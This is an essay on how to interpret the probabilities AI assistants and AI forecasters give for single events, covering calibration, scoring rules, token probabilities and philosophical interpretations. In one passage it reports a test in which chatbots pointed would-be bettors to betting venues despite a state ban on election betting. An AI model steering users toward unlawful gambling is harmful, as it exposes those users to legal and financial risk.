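# What an AI System's Stated Probability for a One-Off Event Should Mean

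## What does an assistant's probability for a single event leave unsaid?

A single-event probability applies to one particular event, such as a country's next election, rather than to a kind of event that recurs, such as rain in April. Bookmakers and intelligence analysts have long used such probabilities. AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models, now give them on request for almost anything. The percentage an assistant writes in its answer is its stated probability, and philosophers and statisticians disagree about what such a number means.

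Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the governing party will win the next national election, and the assistant answers 72%. Another user, who lives near a chemical plant, asks how likely the plant is to have a serious accident this year, and the assistant answers 4%.

The election happens only once, so its result can't show whether 72% was the right probability. A win for the governing party would also be consistent with 55% or 95%, and a loss would be consistent with 72%, which left a 28% chance of losing. Similarly, a quiet year at the plant is consistent with 4%, but also with 0.1% or 20%. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. By contrast, if an assistant gets the date of a treaty wrong, a reader can find the error by checking a reference book.

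People ask for these numbers, and some bet on them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where customers bet on events. His product is an AI forecaster, a language model with search tools and a fixed research procedure. The post's author asked a rival forecaster, from the company FutureSearch, how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, drew on 212 sources, cost $8 in credits, and came out at 7%. The founder's system gave 8.8%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but two systems that read much the same material could easily share a mistake, and whatever happens by 2040 will be compatible with both figures.

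People use ordinary chatbots for the same purpose. *ChatGPT + $20k + Grammys*, a post on the personal blog Whirligig Bear, describes using ChatGPT to price prediction-market contracts and warns that the models sometimes return garbage. The companies are building for this demand. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, reported that ChatGPT had begun to display the exchange's odds on football matches. In a test at Princeton, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, told five chatbots that they lived in Austin and wanted to put $100 on the Texas Senate race, and asked for the odds and a place to bet. In 48 of 50 runs the chatbot pointed them to a betting venue, although Texas law prohibits betting on elections. The researchers wrote the question themselves, so the test shows how chatbots answer it but not how many users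 ask it. The closest evidence on the number of users comes from McQue (2026), who reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information, but that reporting concerned voting facts and advice on candidates, not odds.

When an assistant has access to live market data, the percentage in its answer may simply be copied from a market price. A reader who sees only "72%" can't even tell whether it was.

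### How likely, and how sure

A percentage can express either how likely an event is or how sure the system is that its answer is right. An assistant that answers "Canberra, 95% confident" when asked for Australia's capital is stating how sure it is of its answer. If the question is how likely a fair coin is to land heads, the percentage is itself the answer, 50%, and the system can be as sure of that answer as of anything.

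Forecasts blur confidence and probability. An assistant that has to name the winner of the election might reply "the governing party, 72% confident". This states confidence in a call, but it equals the probability of the event because the question has only two answers. A similar reply about the plant would be "no accident, 96% confident", which sounds very different from "4%" but means the same thing. A reply such as "4%, high confidence" gives both a probability for the accident and a separate, vaguer claim that 4% is well-founded.

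An assistant's probability for a single event doesn't show how well founded it is, which can matter a good deal. Suppose records from thousands of nearly identical plants show serious accidents in 4% of plant-years, and nothing distinguishes this plant from the rest. Now suppose instead that the risk depends entirely on whether the owner has replaced a faulty valve. It is 1% with the new valve and 7% with the old one. Nobody outside the company knows which is in place, so the assistant treats the two as equally likely and averages the two risks to get 4% again. The user sees the same number in both cases, but a phone call to the plant would change it only in the second, to either 1% or 7%.

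A newsletter writer's experiment roughly illustrates how much an answer can depend on one body of information. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) had ten chatbots predict the American congressional elections. All ten predicted that the Democrats would win the Senate when they had polls and betting markets to read, but six chose the Republicans without the polls. Wheeler required them to name a winner without hedging, so they gave no percentages, but a percentage would not have revealed this dependence either.

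### What the rules of probability settle

Mathematicians agree on the basic rules of probability, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov put into their standard form in 1933. No probability is below 0, something certain to happen has probability 1 (100%), and if two outcomes cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. So if the governing party has a 72% probability of winning, it has a 28% probability of not winning. If the main opposition party has a 25% probability of winning, 3% remains for everyone else.

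The probability of a win *given* a lead in the final polls is the probability of leading and winning, divided by the probability of leading. An assistant that gives 60% to "leads and wins" and 75% to "leads" is therefore committed to 80% for a win given a lead. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys this definition and the other rules of probability. Readers can tell before the election that an assistant is incoherent if, on the same evidence, it gives the governing party a 72% chance of winning in one answer and a 40% chance of losing in the next.

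But coherence is easy to achieve, since an assistant that gave the governing party a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of losing would satisfy the rules just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the axioms as "silent regarding the initial assignment of probabilities", apart from assigning 1 to what must happen and 0 to what cannot. The axioms don't even establish that the numbers measure uncertainty. The fractions of a country's area that its provinces cover follow the same rules, because they are never negative and add up to 1, but nobody treats them as probabilities.

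The mathematics is compatible with several accounts of what 72% means, and four of them matter for AI forecasts. On the frequency reading, 72% is how often governing parties in this sort of position win. A related reading treats it as a chance, a probability that exists in the world whatever anyone believes. On the belief reading, it reports or expresses the speaker's credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. On the evidence reading, it is how strongly a stated body of evidence, such as this month's polls and economic figures, supports a win. On the track-record reading, it is the output of a method whose forecasts have matched outcomes over many events.

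The first three readings roughly match the main concepts of probability that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes: physical probability, personal confidence and evidential support. The encyclopedia's list doesn't include the track-record reading as a separate concept. That reading is closer to a suggestion in the Astral Codex Ten post that people could certify a forecasting algorithm by its results on a benchmark and then rely on its verdicts on contested questions.

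### Reference classes, resolution and calibration

Whatever forecasters think the number means, they usually start with similar cases, called the reference class. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in that class. Whirligig Bear describes how ChatGPT, when asked to "price this contract like a Superforecaster" (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), generates base rates for the class and then adjusts them for the news it finds.

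Every event belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different rate. With invented figures, the yearly accident rate might be 0.5% for chemical plants, 2% for plants that store chlorine, 3% for plants more than forty years old and 9% for plants that failed their last inspection. The plant the user asked about belongs to all four groups, and all four rates could be accurate without settling which one to use. Narrowing the class until it fits the plant exactly leaves a class of one, which gives no useful rate. The same problem arises sooner with the election, because a country may have held only twenty national elections under its present system, few of them with an economy or a leader like today's.

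The event also needs a definition. Whoever writes a forecasting question sets rules in advance for deciding the outcome. "The governing party wins" could mean that it gets the most votes, gets the most seats, or leads the next government, and in a country with coalition governments one of these can happen without the others. "Serious accident" could include or exclude a fire that injures nobody. Two assistants that answer 4% and 9% may agree entirely about the plant and differ only about what counts as a serious accident.

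The question about colds was ambiguous even though its author tried to be precise. A human superforecaster gave a range of 5 to 10%, depending on how the wording was read. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, and one obstacle it listed was that the United States has no routine count of colds across the population, so a fall of more than half would be hard to demonstrate even if it happened. It is therefore unclear whether the 7% is the probability that colds fall by more than half or that somebody manages to show it. Loose wording costs people money on betting exchanges, where, Astral Codex Ten complains, some participants exploit resolution rules that depart from the common-sense meaning of the question.

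Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, and it can be checked once many questions have resolved. When a well-calibrated assistant gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. If an assistant gave each of 500 chemical plants a 4% chance of a serious accident this year, about 20 accidents would fit its forecasts. Five would suggest that its probabilities are too high, and sixty that they are far too low. A forecast for a single plant cannot be checked this way, because calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts. Much of the dispute between the four readings is about whether that calibration gives any authority to a single forecast in the collection.

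Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. If governing parties win 60% of elections, an assistant that gives them a 60% chance every time is calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish one election from another. Forecasters use "sharpness" to mean how far forecasts move from the base rate towards 0 or 1, and a good forecaster is sharp while staying calibrated.

### The Brier score

Each forecast gets its own Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the governing party wins, the 72% forecast scores (0.72 − 1)², about 0.08; if it loses, the score is 0.72², about 0.52. The 4% forecast scores 0.0016 after a year without an accident and about 0.92 after a year with one. Averaging these scores over many questions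 lets us compare forecasters who answered the same set.

Published results often use a scale that is easier to read than the Brier score. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains the index of ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, with two reference points: a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50-50 to everything scores 50. Subtracting the square root of the average Brier score from 1 and multiplying by 100 gives both scores. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, and the best AI forecasters now nearly match that. Harford points out that a person could also score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to a list of events that all happened and 31.1% to a list that all failed to happen. That person would have a decent average score but be badly calibrated, because the events given 68.9% would happen every time.

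The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 70% and wonders what to say. By the forecaster's own lights there is a 70% probability of being scored against a 1 and a 30% probability of being scored against a 0, so the expected scores are:

- saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- saying 90%: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

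Exaggerating makes the expected score worse, and understating confidence by saying 50% makes it worse by the same amount, also giving 0.25. In general, someone who believes *p* and says *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the event and doesn't depend on *q*. The second is a penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, as they do here.

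Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would do best to claim certainty. A forecaster who believed in a 4% risk at the plant would do best to say 0%, which would hide the risk from the neighbours. Under the Brier score, that forecaster does better to say 4%, but only slightly, with an expected penalty of 0.0384 against 0.04 for saying 0%.

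The argument assumes a forecaster who can hold one probability and write down another, as people clearly can. It isn't obvious what in a language model would correspond to the privately held 70%, and the answer depends on how the model produces the percentage it states.

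## How does a language model arrive at the number?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. The model therefore produces probabilities even when no one asks for a forecast. Researchers have treated at least three quantities as the model's probability for an event.

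In the election example, with invented figures, a user could ask "Will the governing party win? Answer yes or no" and look up the token probability of "yes", which might be 0.96. If the user instead let the model reason before answering and asked a hundred times, 85 of the answers might be "yes". If the user asked for a percentage, the model might write 72%. These figures don't contradict each other, because the 0.96 is the probability that the model's next token is "yes", the 85% is how often it answers "yes" after reasoning, and only the 72% is a statement about the election.

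If the model answers in one word without reasoning, the share of "yes" answers over many runs approaches the token probability of "yes". The two figures differ when the model reasons first. After a paragraph arguing that the governing party will win, the token probability of "yes" is close to 1, but another run may argue the opposite and make "no" almost certain.

Wording also matters, because many phrases can express the same outcome. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase has changed, but the total probability of an urgent case is still 0.60.

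The stated percentage comes out of the same token-by-token process. The model might give "72" a token probability of 0.3 and "70" a token probability of 0.25, and the user sees whichever token the software picks. The answer usually varies only modestly between runs. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports that across five full runs of a forecaster built on GPT-5.4, the answers to a question had an average standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which covers forecasts of whether cancer drug trials would be completed, the typical figure was about 2 points for all four models. But one of them, DeepSeek, answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and for about a fifth of the trials it was asked about repeatedly, its answer jumped between 0 and 100 from one run to another, which someone who asked only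 once would not have seen.

The percentage also does not simply report the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that when Google's Gemma 3 answered questions, six summaries of each answer's token probabilities together explained only about 10% of the variation in its stated confidence. Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even for the same answers.

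*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of repeated answers that agree is well calibrated in models that have only been through pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Roughly, when 70% of such a model's answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a model with 70% agreement and 60% accuracy could improve its predictions through a simple adjustment, and pretraining tends to find simple adjustments. Reinforcement learning that taught the models to follow instructions broke this calibration, and so did letting them reason step by step. Assistants have usually had this kind of training, and they often reason step by step.

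### The case against token probabilities

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives a reason why token probabilities make poor forecasts: different stages of training push the model toward different distributions, and none of the usual stages pushes it toward the probabilities of events.

Pretraining teaches a model to match what people write, which differs from what happens because people leave out the obvious. Models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Next, developers train the model on examples of helpful responses, so it learns to answer as a good assistant would. Then they reward it for responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. Because they reward each response separately, the model gets the most reward by always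 giving the highest-rated one, although developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model.

Suppose that 72% is the right probability for the election and the model has learned this. If it always answers "yes", it has a 72% chance of being right. If it answers "yes" at random 72% of the time and "no" otherwise, its chance of being right falls to 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%. A model trained to answer correctly should therefore give "yes" a token probability close to 1. Researchers who compare this token probability with the 72% often conclude that the model is overconfident. Wagner and Abend call this a "category error" because the two numbers aren't supposed to match.

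*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) shows how far a model's token probabilities can be from the actual chances of an event. When asked to flip a coin, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both answered "heads" in all ten runs, with an average token probability of at least 0.998 even when the prompt specified a fair coin. When asked to roll a die, both always rolled a 4. The researchers asked for a flip rather than a forecast, so the test doesn't measure forecasting ability, but anyone who read those token probabilities as the coin's chance of landing heads would be badly misled.

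Wagner and Abend propose having the model write the probability as part of its output. The number is then the answer itself, so training for accuracy rewards the model for writing 72%. They call this "the only theoretically sound method" in the abstract in the conference listing, headed *Position*, but make an exception for a separately trained probability estimator in the text of May 2026. They concede that the percentages models write are often poorly calibrated. They argue that better training can fix this, whereas training models to answer questions better pushes token probabilities further from the probabilities of events.

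Some forecasters use token probabilities successfully. The one in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) had a Brier score of 0.186, 19% better than plain GPT-4o. Dixon grouped phrases by meaning, fitted a correction on one set of cases and tested it on others, and got better probabilities than the ones the same models printed. Token probabilities therefore contain useful information about events, but Dixon corrects them before using them. In the medical example, the correction lowers the probability of an urgent case from 0.60 to 0.51. The method is therefore more an example of Wagner and Abend's exception than a refutation of their argument.

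### Inside an AI forecaster

An ordinary assistant may reason briefly and write a percentage, but an AI forecaster does more work first. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern as a loop in which the model chooses an action such as a search, reads the result, and repeats until it gives a forecast. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) detail one such system, which they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Invented forecasts for the election question can illustrate its procedure.

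Ten agents, each a separate run of a language model, start by searching the news independently. Each agent chooses its next query based on what it has found. After finding a poll that shows a close race, for example, it might look up the rules for forming a coalition. Searching makes the forecasts much more accurate. On 64 prediction-market questions that resolved within two weeks of being asked, the system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The developers blocked access to market prices in this test because the system might otherwise have relied on them.

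Each agent then reasons from its evidence to a probability. It might start with a base rate of 60% for governing parties and raise its estimate if the party leads in the polls. A single run is unreliable because the agent can miss an important fact or stick with the wrong base rate, so the system averages the probabilities from all ten.

Because the Brier score squares errors, averaging different forecasts always gives a better score than the forecasts get on average. Suppose one agent forecasts 62% and another forecasts 82%. If the party wins, their scores are 0.144 and 0.032, which average 0.088, while a single forecast of 72% scores 0.078 (lower is better). The averaged forecast is also better by 0.01 if the party loses. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, averaging ten forecasts improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140.

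A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among the forecasts. For example, two agents may have taken their base rate from governing parties worldwide, and the rest from this country alone. The supervisor runs more searches to resolve the disagreement, and its revised forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence in the change. This brought the score to 0.1125. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts and produced its own without searching scored 0.1168, which was worse than the plain average.

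Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, probably because of their training on human feedback, so the system's last step moves the forecast away from 50%. It converts the probability to odds and raises them to the power of √3, about 1.73. A forecast of 63% has odds of 1.70 to 1, which become 2.51 to 1, or 72%. The same correction would turn 14% for an accident at the chemical plant into 4%. The complete system scored 0.1076, so the correction improved the score more than either the averaging or the supervisor did.

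The user reads 72%, which perhaps none of the ten agents wrote. That figure also depends on the exponent, which the developers took from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. With an exponent of 1.5, the same evidence and reasoning would have produced 69%.

Other systems calculate the number from several scenarios. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic's model gives each scenario a weight and a spread of dates on which the event might happen. Software then adds up the probability that falls before the deadline. For the plant, one scenario might be that a worn valve fails within months, and another that the plant runs safely for decades.

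### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model to forecast, using questions whose outcomes they already know. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about events in the news, such as whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 2026. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date. For each question it wrote eight responses, each reasoning toward a probability, and the researchers scored each probability against the outcome with a proper scoring rule. The training procedure then made responses that scored better than the average for their question more likely, and the others less likely.

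On any single question, this method rewards luck. If the governing party wins, a response that said 95% scores better than one that said 72%, even if 95% was reckless. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this noise among the method's main difficulties. The remedy is to train on many questions. Suppose the model can't tell this election apart from a few hundred other training questions, and 72% of them resolve "yes". Answering 72% to all of them then scores better on average than answering 95%, just as a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

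The reward also has to depend on the stated probability. *SanSi* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one trains the answer but not the probability.

Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 965 further questions. Training with the Brier score as the reward lowered the average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. For comparison, 28.5% of the events happened, and giving that probability every time would have scored 0.204. The calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred, fell from 0.110 to 0.057.

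They also trained the model with four other proper scoring rules. One of these, the logarithmic rule, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It produced almost the same Brier score and a lower calibration error, 0.043. A rule that concentrates on errors near 50% left the calibration error at 0.095. In theory, a forecaster expects its best score under every proper rule when it states the probability it believes, but with limited training the rules produced models that forecast differently. Most of the rules had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

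Turtel and colleagues supplied the articles. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained the searching as well, using the model GLM-4.5-Air and 1,028 events, most of which it had to forecast on several dates as news came in. On 230 other events its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the Brier score adds up the errors over every possible outcome, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

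They swapped the articles between models to find the source of the gain. When both models read the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. The articles the trained model found improved forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into a number more accurately, rather than from finding better evidence.

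A common training method divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. When Ye and colleagues kept that step, the model picked the right outcome about as often as it did without it, but its probabilities were too extreme. A training detail this small could be why a user reads 85% instead of 72%.

Many assistants may never have been trained explicitly for forecasting. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that, to its knowledge, off-the-shelf models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had not been. When developers do train a model this way, its stated probabilities tend to score well across the training questions, which can lend some support to every interpretation of the 72%.

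Training pulls the number towards the frequency of "yes" outcomes among questions that the model treats alike, though nobody has listed those questions. The outcomes would train the model in the same way whether or not elections have objective chances. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating their credence, but it would shape the output of a system without credences just as well. The model bases its forecast on a dated set of articles, as the evidence reading says it should, but the score compares the forecast with what happened, not with how strongly the articles supported a "yes".

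The track-record reading fits most easily, because the training matches forecasts to outcomes over many events. But the record covers only particular kinds of question. Turtel and colleagues used questions from the news about events 7 to 90 days ahead, which are quite different from a question about a year's risk at a chemical plant that has never been in the news.

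## Could the number be a frequency or a physical chance?

The simplest version of the frequency reading comes from the nineteenth-century English logician John Venn, who held that a probability is nothing more than a proportion. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls finite frequentism, the probability of an outcome in a class of actual cases is the share of those cases in which it occurred. Suppose, with invented figures, that chlorine-storing plants more than forty years old have run for 2,500 plant-years and had a serious accident in 100 of them. The probability of a serious accident in such a plant-year is then 4%, and anyone with the records can check it.

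This view gives odd results for small classes. A coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0% or 100%, however it is weighted, and the same goes for the next election if it is in a class of its own. A country that has held twenty elections can have a rate of 70% or 75% but nothing in between, and the smallest class that gives exactly 72% has 25 members. If a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses, most people would say that the probability was 50% all along and the tosses were a fluke. A finite frequentist can't say this about those ten tosses, because on that view the observed frequency is the probability.

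### The long run

Partly to avoid these problems, Venn, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and the mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability by the long run instead of actual counts. On their view, the probability of heads is the value that the share of heads would approach if the tossing never stopped. For any margin, such as one percentage point, the share would eventually come within that margin of the value and stay there.

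Von Mises added a condition to capture randomness. If a coin alternated between heads and tails forever, the share of heads would approach 50%, but a gambler who bet on every second toss could win every time. Von Mises therefore required that the share stay the same in any endless series of tosses picked out by a rule that uses only a toss's position and the earlier results. He called a sequence that meets both conditions a collective and defined probability only within one.

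A single event has no long run, so on this definition it has no probability. Von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, limited the theory to "mass phenomena and repetitive events", such as games of chance. Insurers can know the death rate among 41-year-old men, but he thought the phrase "probability of death" was meaningless when applied to one of those men, even for someone who knew everything about his health. On this view, the probability of a particular result in the next election would also be meaningless.

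Von Mises also argued that one man belongs to many classes with different death rates. C. D. Broad (1937) pointed out that this is a separate argument from the claim that single events have no probabilities. An assistant could answer the argument about classes by naming the class it used. But if single events have no probabilities, the assistant's number would still describe only that class and not this election.

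Von Mises's definition excludes more than he seems to have wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a collective is infinite, so the "probability of death" should be as meaningless for a million people as for one. No finite set of results, however large, limits what value the frequency would approach in an endless sequence.

It is also unclear what an endless series of elections would be. If every voter, candidate and news story were the same each time, the same party would presumably win each time, and the frequency would be 0% or 100%. For the frequency to be 72%, something has to vary, perhaps the weather or the timing of a scandal, and the share of wins then depends on what varies and by how much. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* describes how a frequentist might still bet on a single election. Asked in June 2016 about Hillary Clinton's chances, the frequentist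 would gladly pay $1 for a ticket worth $20 if she won, but would insist that the reasoning behind the bet wasn't rigorous enough for a scientific journal.

### Four base rates for one election

A less strict frequentist might let the assistant quote the base rate of a suitable class. In the example, the governing party has been in office for nine years, the economy is growing, and the leader who won the last election is standing again. The counts below are invented.

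| Past elections in which the governing party... | Elections | Wins | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| stood for re-election (all cases) | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| had a growing economy | 250 | 170 | 68% |
| had the same leader as last time | 150 | 111 | 74% |
| had been in power for over eight years | 80 | 36 | 45% |

As with the plant, all four rates apply. An assistant determined to defend 72% could also look for a class that fits, such as recent elections in neighbouring countries, if governing parties won 18 of the last 25. Some classes are plainly silly, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a class made up of the entry's author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half its members are under seven feet tall, but nobody would say that the author has a 50% probability of being under seven feet.

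Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Combining the growing economy with the same leader leaves 100 elections, of which governing parties won 78%. Adding the long spell in power leaves 12 elections, of which they won 7, or 58%. That class fits better, but a long-run rate anywhere from about 30% to 85% could easily have produced 7 wins in 12. If the party also governs in a coalition, perhaps two elections are left, and specifying the country may leave none.

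So the advice depends on how many cases are enough to be reliable, and even a fixed minimum may not settle which class to use. Suppose the minimum is fifty elections. The class with a growing economy and the same leader is large enough, and governing parties won 78% of those elections. But there are also fifty elections in which the economy was growing and the party had been in power for over eight years, and governing parties won 25 of them, or 50%. Neither class contains the other, and only twelve elections belong to both, which is too few to use. In such cases Reichenbach recommended collecting more data on the overlap, which is possible for patients or machine parts, but forecasters can't hold more elections.

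A statistician would probably fit a model to all 400 elections and estimate the effect of each feature, which uses the data better than discarding most of it. But the statistician still has to choose the features and decide how they combine, and different reasonable choices will give different answers. The model's output for this election is also no longer a count of anything, so finite frequentism can't explain what it means, even though it may be a good forecast.

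### Does every interpretation have this problem?

Philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as fatal to frequentism. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the rival interpretations face it too. The classical interpretation, for example, divides probability equally among the possible outcomes. The governing party's probability of winning is therefore 50% if the outcomes are "wins" and "doesn't win", but 33% if they are wins for the governing party, the main opposition and anyone else.

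If the number is a degree of belief, a person can hold a belief to degree 0.72 without consulting any reference class. But if the rules of probability are the only constraint on belief, 10% is as acceptable as 72%. Anyone who wants beliefs to reflect evidence is likely to add a rule such as "match your credence to the known frequency", and then has to say which frequency. Hájek objects more generally that the versions that avoid this problem do so by giving little guidance about what to believe or do.

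The same dispute has come up in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat probabilities for individual patients as credences, partly to avoid such difficulties. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the real problem is deciding which objective considerations matter in the individual case, and that Fuller's proposal doesn't solve it. This seems right, because a doctor who calls the number a credence still has to decide whether to start from the death rate for smokers or for people in their forties.

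Hájek responds that every probability is relative to some condition. The election result can therefore have a probability of 60% relative to one class and 74% relative to another without conflict, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. He concedes that this does not settle which probability to rely on.

*The propensity theory* (2007) makes the bolder claim that a causal model combined with decision theory solves the problem. A causal model at least gives a reason to prefer some reference classes to others. Engineers know that corrosion makes valves fail, so they have grounds for grouping plants by age rather than by the colour of the factory gate. Forecasters know much less about what causes election results. They may disagree about whether nine years in power loses a party votes or merely tends to coincide with things that do.

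### A chance for this election alone

Karl Popper wanted to make sense of statements such as "this radium atom has a 50% probability of decaying within 1,600 years", which seem to be about a single atom. In 1957 he proposed that such a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of the whole experimental arrangement. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had earlier said that dice have a similar property, which he called a "would-be".

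Popper initially defined a propensity as a tendency to produce outcomes with a certain long-run frequency. David Miller and others, along with Popper himself in later work, held that it is a tendency to produce a particular result on a single occasion. On the long-run view, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land on 3 in a sixth of a long series of throws. On the single-case view, it has a weak tendency to land on 3 this time, and 1/6 measures the strength of that tendency.

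Only the single-case view gives the election a chance of its own. Donald Gillies defends the long-run view in *Varieties of propensity* (2000). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that statements about single-case propensities are untestable and so "metaphysical rather than scientific". In *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories* (2014), Suárez criticizes Gillies's theory for identifying propensities with probabilities, the step meant to make the theory testable.

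Paul Humphreys raised a problem for treating probabilities as propensities, or physical tendencies. A cause can have a probability given its effect, but an effect apparently has no tendency to produce its cause. For example, forecasters often ask how probable it is that a party has wide support, given that it leads in a poll. The poll doesn't produce the support, so this probability can't be a tendency of the poll to bring it about. Even if propensities exist, then, they can't be what all the probabilities in a forecast refer to.

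It is unclear whether an election outcome has a physical chance at all. Arbital describes a hypothetical prediction market that gives Clinton 60% one day and 80% a week later. Her real chance of winning probably didn't change that fast, so the price was poor evidence of it. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a single-case chance can change over time, and a scandal might really move it by 20 points. The chance may also depend on the level of description. Wroński (2020), in *Objective Consequentialism and the Plurality of Chances*, argues that one outcome can have several chances, and compares this with the reference class problem. A description of the polls and the economy might be compatible with either result, while a complete physical description of every voter might determine who wins.

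Some philosophers tie chance to the laws of nature instead. David Lewis proposed that the laws are the best summary of everything that ever happens, judged by simplicity, informativeness and fit with the facts. He took chances to be the probabilities in that summary. On this account, an election result could have a chance without any mysterious tendency. But someone would have to know the summary to find out what the chance was.

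A forecaster can learn almost nothing about the chance of an election outcome from the election's single result. Physicists can learn the chance that a radium atom decays because they can watch enormous numbers of atoms and have good reason to think them alike. A forecaster has to estimate an election's chance from other elections, which means choosing a reference class again. Nobody knows the chance, though if someone did, it would presumably be the right probability for them to assign.

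Another, more direct reason to doubt that an assistant's percentage states a chance is that the percentage can be reasonable even when it doesn't match the chance. The plant's accident risk was either 1% or 7%, depending on a valve, so the assistant's 4% was certainly false as a statement of that risk, but it was still a sensible answer. Similarly, an assistant may reasonably say 72% after the polls close, even though the votes cast have already settled the result.

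### Vervoort's proposal

*A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, 2026) defends a revised version of von Mises's frequentism and concludes that the problem of single-case probabilities rests on a confusion. A system shows "frequency stabilisation" if an experimenter can repeat a trial on it many times under the same conditions, and the share of each outcome settles to within some margin, δ, of a constant. On this view, only outcomes of such systems have probabilities, and an outcome's probability is its share. The conditions include whatever starts the trial and whatever records the result. If a robot throws darts and its arm weakens, the conditions have changed, and the old probability no longer applies.

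The margin, which replaces von Mises's infinite sequences, typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. For the invented elections, it is about 5 percentage points for all 400 and 29 points for the class of twelve. A margin of one point would take 10,000 elections, and parties and voting rules would change long before a country had held them.

Vervoort expects this sort of instability wherever people are involved. The number of cars parked in a street looks random, but a new shop can change how often the street is full. He calls such unstable frequencies "quasi-probabilities" and thinks they have some practical value. He thinks it makes no sense to speak of the probability of an event that no one can repeat, such as a dictator starting a world war, though people may assign such an event a "subjective *likelihood*".

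This position is consistent, but it resolves little for the user of an assistant, who may accept that 72% isn't a scientific probability and still want to know what the number means and whether to trust it. Some of von Mises's critics made the same complaint about his original theory, which they thought ignored the single case rather than solving it. Vervoort also allows subjective likelihoods, which leaves the number to be explained as a degree of belief.

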